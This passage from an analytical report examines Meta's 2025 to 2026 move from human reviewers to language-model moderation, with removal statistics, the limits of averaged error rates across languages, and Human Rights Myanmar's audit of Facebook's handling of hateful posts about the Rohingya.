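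The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of training data in Egyptian Arabic may lead a model to rely on the few words it recognizes, and it would then flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones, as Sabadin and colleagues describe. Their test cannot separate the two explanations, because either could make a model perform worse than the annotators.

The study also does not show that judging behaviour would work better, since none of the five systems was designed to do that. The researchers say so, and note that test sets for harms such as grooming and scams do not yet exist in the form they need. They also have a commercial interest in the answer. Sabadin runs Tuteliq, a Swedish company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, Harding is its chief scientific officer, and Kingston advises it. They disclosed this, tested no product of their own, and published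 their code and every system's output. Because others can check the error rates, the commercial interest calls for more caution about their explanation than about their numbers.

This test probably understates the problem for smaller languages. All eleven languages, including Arabic and Hindi, have large amounts of text online, unlike low-resource languages such as Tigrinya. Hindi in Latin letters comes closest to being low-resource, because models are trained on much less of it than of Hindi in Devanagari. The guard models missed the most hate speech there.

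## Meta's move to language models and a new audit in Myanmar, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Meta cut back its searches for hate speech, and in 2026 it began to replace human reviewers with large language models. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but its statements include no error rates by language. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems misread nuance, especially outside English. Human Rights Myanmar carried out the most detailed recent outside check on one country, following 232 hateful Facebook posts. Facebook rejected most of the group's reports and appeals, and 84 of the posts stayed online.

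### Fewer searches for hate speech

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a policy of "more speech, fewer mistakes". Meta would still use software to search for illegal posts and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less severe violations, it would rely more on users' reports, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta also changed its hate speech rules. These changes took effect worldwide immediately, while some other changes began in the United States, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025).

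Human Rights Myanmar used Meta's transparency reports to compare Facebook's global removals before and after the announcement. Meta now calls hate speech "hateful conduct."

| | July to December 2024 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct, items removed | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Hateful conduct, proactive rate | 95% | 66% to 74% |
| Violence and incitement, items removed | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
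| Violence and incitement, proactive rate | 98% | 71% to 81% |

Multiplying the removals by the proactive rates shows that the decline came from hateful items Facebook found itself, which fell from about 11.6 million in the second half of 2024 to between 1.7 and 1.9 million a year later. Removals that began with a user's report hardly changed, from about 0.6 million to between 0.7 and 0.9 million, so they did not make up for the searches that Facebook had stopped.

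The figures do not measure how much more hate speech stayed up. Some of the posts Facebook removed in 2024 were harmless, and the new rules may allow some posts that the old rules banned.

Meta reported early in 2025 that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while violations remained about as common as before in most areas. It gave no such figure for other countries. A fall in mistakes does not prove that detection became more accurate, because Meta could also make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts. If 10% of removals are wrong, cutting removals from 1,000 to 500 cuts mistakes from 100 to 50. Speakers of African American English may still have benefited, since classifiers had flagged many of their harmless posts, but Meta did not publish figures by dialect.

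The policy is riskier where reporting works badly. In Ethiopia, for example, users had been less likely to complete a report than in any other country Facebook considered at risk.

### Languages spoken by 98% of people online

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would bring in "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and use fewer outside contractors to moderate posts. Meta did not name the technology in the announcement, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the systems as built on large language models. Meta said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, "far beyond" its earlier coverage of around 80 languages, and could adapt to slang, code words and regional meanings of emojis.

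The size of this improvement is unclear because the old figure counts languages and the new one counts people. A few dozen large languages account for most internet users, so 80 languages may already have covered a large majority of those users. Covering more languages could still matter a great deal to the people who speak them.

Coverage is also different from accuracy. Qwen3Guard covers Arabic, for example, but did little better than chance on difficult Arabic cases.

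Meta did publish some early test results:

- The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

None of these results concerns hate speech, and Meta did not break any of them down by language. Scams and impersonation also leave clues outside the text. In one of Meta's examples, a system detected a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. In another, it identified a fake shop from its web address and unusually low prices. A system can use such clues without knowing much of the local language, but it needs to know the language to recognize that "daytime hyenas" refers to Tigrayans.

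According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only after it has consistently performed better than current methods. People still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

This procedure is sensible for a language with many experienced reviewers, but in a language with few, Meta has less to compare the system with. "Better than current methods" can also be a low standard. A system could beat Facebook's existing moderation in Tigrinya, for instance, and still miss most of the hate speech. Tigrinya speakers would still be better protected than before, which is a good argument for using language models in places that Meta has neglected. Meta does not say whether a system has to pass the test separately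 in each language.

### Half of the review requests

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers, and that Meta planned to raise this share to around 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026).

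The Decoder's account of the report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, but Ekonomichna Pravda's account, *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, dates it to 2026. The later date fits better with Meta's March announcement, which described the new systems as experimental.

Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality instead. Employees complained that the company was moving too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few ways to measure how well the models worked. Meta rejected this criticism too.

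Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta trained its moderation models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. The models can therefore learn the reviewers' mistakes, as BSR suspected Meta's Arabic classifier had done. The models also have few past decisions to learn from in languages with few reviewers. As models take over the reviewing, people make fewer new decisions that Meta could use to correct the models.

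### What an average can hide

In response to critics, Meta said that in tests its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. If both figures hold for hate speech, the systems wrongly flag fewer posts and miss less hate speech than humans do.

Neither figure is broken down by language, dialect or type of violation. To see why that matters, suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases in every language, and nine out of ten test cases are in languages the model handles well.

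| | Test cases | Human mistakes | Model mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages the model handles well | 900 | 90 | 72 | 20% fewer |
| Other languages | 100 | 10 | 15 | 50% more |
| All languages | 1,000 | 100 | 87 | 13% fewer |

Meta could truthfully report this result as 13% fewer mistakes, even though speakers of the other languages would face 50% more mistakes than before. Its real results may be much more even, but nobody outside the company can tell without separate figures by language.

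Meta also has not explained what it counts as a mistake or how often its human reviewers make one. A 13% reduction would lower a 10% error rate to 8.7%. Reviewers might be wrong 30% of the time on difficult posts in a language they know poorly, and the same reduction would still leave an error rate of about 26%.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta gave the same two figures in June, while it was switching from Gemini to Muse Spark, and again in late November, when it called them the result of its "latest tests".

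### Employees on errors outside English

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published further complaints from Meta employees. They said the automated systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that broke no rule (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee said it had become much harder to reach a person at Meta who could fix a mistake.

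The employees described "skeleton teams", which left Meta with fewer people to catch the systems' errors. Accounts of the Guardian's report disagree about the size of the cuts. Some teams kept half or two-thirds of their staff according to Harrison Dupré, but lost half or two-thirds according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The number may have risen partly because more users contacted the group or because it monitored the platforms more closely. The totals also do not show how many takedowns were wrong or which languages the users wrote in.

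Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone, that claims of political bias were baseless, and that users can appeal. It also repeated the averages of 13% and 10%. The employees' main complaint could still be true, because a system can improve on average while getting worse in some languages. But the complaint is hard to assess, because the employees are anonymous and neither account of their claims includes an error rate or an example in a particular language. Their description fits the results for guard models, which did much worse in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in English.

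### The six factors of the Rabat test

From August 2025 to July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar monitored the three social media platforms that people in Myanmar use most and examined what happened to actual posts. It found 232 hateful posts on Facebook, 301 on Telegram and 79 on TikTok. Its 2026 study focuses on Facebook.

To decide which posts to include, the group used the UN's Rabat Plan of Action. The Rabat test considers six factors:

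1. the social and political context;
2. who is speaking, and how much influence that person has;
3. what the speaker wants to achieve;
4. what the message says and how it says it;
5. how widely it spreads;
6. how likely it is to contribute to harm, and how soon.

An invented example is the sentence "It is time they left our town", written about a religious minority. If a teenager in a peaceful country writes it to 20 followers, the law should probably protect it. If an army commander writes it to a million followers while his troops surround the minority's villages, it may be incitement. The content is the same, but the other five factors can all support the opposite conclusion. A detector that receives only the text cannot apply the test, however well it processes the language.

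International law protects most offensive speech, allows states to restrict some discriminatory speech, and requires them to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Human Rights Myanmar included posts it thought a state could or must restrict, and called them "actionable". It gave particular weight to the country's history of violence against minorities.

Outsiders can only partly apply the test. The group often could not know who was behind a pseudonym, what the writer intended or how many people had seen the post. It did not publish the posts because doing so could spread hate and endanger people, so other Burmese speakers cannot check its judgements. It also did not report how often its assessors agreed.

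The group argues that the posts should also count as violations of Facebook's rules, which are broader than international law. That is probably true of most of them, but one of the group's categories covers sweeping accusations against people for their "political identity", which most platforms do not protect. Facebook might have had grounds to leave up some of the posts in that category.

### Mockery more often than threats

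Of the Facebook posts, 57% targeted the Rohingya and 33% targeted Muslims in general, with some overlap. Few posts called openly for violence. The next table shows the forms of hate and what had happened to the posts by the end of the study. Almost two-thirds of the posts appear under several forms.

| Form of hate | Share of the 232 posts | Gone within a month | Removed after a report or appeal | Still online |
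|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery, stereotypes and slurs | 75% | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Treating a whole group as criminals | 61% | 59% | 2% | 39% |
| Fabricated events or quotes | 22% | 47% | 11% | 42% |
| Comparison to animals, disease or filth | 14% | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| Sexual or gender-based humiliation | 5% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Incitement to imminent physical harm | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All posts | | 57% | 7% | 36% |

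The 1% for incitement is only two or three posts. It is alarming that all of them stayed up, but they are too few to generalize from. The group had reported the most dangerous posts, all of them incitement, as soon as it found them and excluded them from the study, because leaving them online for a month might have put people at risk. How Facebook handled them is therefore unknown. The group states that including them would not have changed the order of the categories, which suggests that no more than about ten of them were on Facebook.

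Human Rights Myanmar saw no clear pattern in what Facebook removed, but there may be a weak one. The percentages imply that, of the posts still up after the first month, Facebook removed about five of the 13 comparing people to animals or filth after reports and appeals, but only about three of the 58 treating a whole group as criminals. Comparing people to insects is easy to recognize as hateful from the words alone, while an accusation of terrorism can look like news or political argument. The numbers are small and the categories overlap, so the difference could be chance.

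Hate took other forms on Telegram and TikTok, where 13% of the posts across both platforms incited physical harm and 47% targeted women. The group did not collect random samples, so these figures cannot show which platform has more hate. It also could not test moderation on Telegram in the same way, because Telegram did not tell users whether it had reviewed their reports.

### Three reports in a hundred

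The group watched each Facebook post for a month. It then used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar, with no visible link to the organization, to report the posts that were still online, and it appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| First month, before the group reported anything | 132 | 100 |
| After 100 reports | 3 | 97 |
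| After 89 appeals | 13 | 84 |

One of the study's charts shows 140 deletions after the reports, but the correct number is 135. That is the sum of 132 and 3, and also 232 posts minus the 97 that the same chart shows remaining.

Facebook accepted 3 of the 100 reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other 8. It accepted 15% of the appeals, rejected 76% and left 9% undecided. It therefore reversed at least 13 of the 89 rejections.

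For the 132 posts that disappeared early, the group could not tell whether software had found the post, another user had reported it or the writer had deleted it, because Facebook shows the same notice whenever a post becomes unavailable. The 57% is therefore an upper limit on the share of this sample that Facebook's systems removed in the first month.

The sample could also make Facebook look better or worse than it is. Posts that Facebook removed within minutes probably never reached the group, so its sample may contain too many of the posts that Facebook's systems miss. But the group found posts partly through keyword searches, which favour hate that uses known terms, and software should find that kind relatively easily.

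### Rejections after exactly four or five days

Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group submitted them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The times it took to accept reports and appeals varied. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have rejected some complaints automatically when they reached a deadline, perhaps to keep a backlog from growing. The group adds that Facebook might instead process decisions in batches, and says it cannot tell which explanation is right.

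If reviewers or a model read the posts and judged them acceptable, Facebook either has trouble understanding hate speech from Myanmar or applies rules that allow it. If nobody assessed the posts, the rejections aren't evidence of how well Facebook understands them. A language model that could judge reports quickly might then help a great deal, if Meta used it for reports from Myanmar.

The median time to a decision was 4 days for a report and 6.5 days for an appeal. People see most posts soon after publication, so a removal after ten days comes too late to prevent much of the harm. The group also noticed that new accounts with no history quickly received recommendations for discriminatory posts after searching for material about protected groups. It had hoped to measure how far Facebook's algorithms spread such posts, but gave up because platforms disclose too little data.

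### Comparisons that the study could not make

The group did not follow similar posts in English. Facebook might reject 89 of 100 reports from Americans too, in which case the problem would be its whole reporting system. The study also left out harmless posts, so it cannot show how often Facebook wrongly removes them in Myanmar.

No earlier study used the same method either. The 2022 test with Burmese advertisements cannot serve as a baseline, because Facebook handles advertisements differently from posts. Human Rights Myanmar considers its findings consistent with the global fall in removals after January 2025, but acknowledges it cannot prove that the new policy caused them. The study also does not test Meta's new systems. It began seven months before the March 2026 announcement, and the group did not compare results from before and after that date or know whether a person or a model had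 made a given decision.

Meta could answer some of these questions from its own records, but it now publishes less detail about Myanmar than it did in 2018, when it gave a proactive rate for the country. Its enforcement reports contain only global totals and appear every six months instead of every three. Human Rights Myanmar found only one public independent assessment of these reports, from 2021. The group wants Meta to publish figures for high-risk countries and to explain what software, employees and contractors each do.

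### The Oversight Board's consultation

In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Meta's Oversight Board welcomed the new systems' greater capacity but warned about bias, invented answers and crises that develop faster than safeguards. It called for regular audits based on how the models actually perform, and for independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating.

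On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board announced research into how companies can use language models for moderation while respecting free expression and reducing harm (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). Later that month, it criticized Meta for wrongly acting against political accounts in the United States and Brazil. It said automated tools "must take language, nuance, and political context into account" and that Meta had yet to publish figures that properly measure how well its enforcement works (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*).

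CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that monitors antisemitism in Arabic and English, acknowledged in its response to the consultation that language models could review more posts and leave harder cases to people. But it warned that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless. One Instagram video showed an AI-generated Hitler dancing at Auschwitz, with a caption that combined "6 million" with a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The pun does not work in Arabic or Burmese, so testing a model on coded hate in those languages would require speakers who know the local codes, not just translated English cases.
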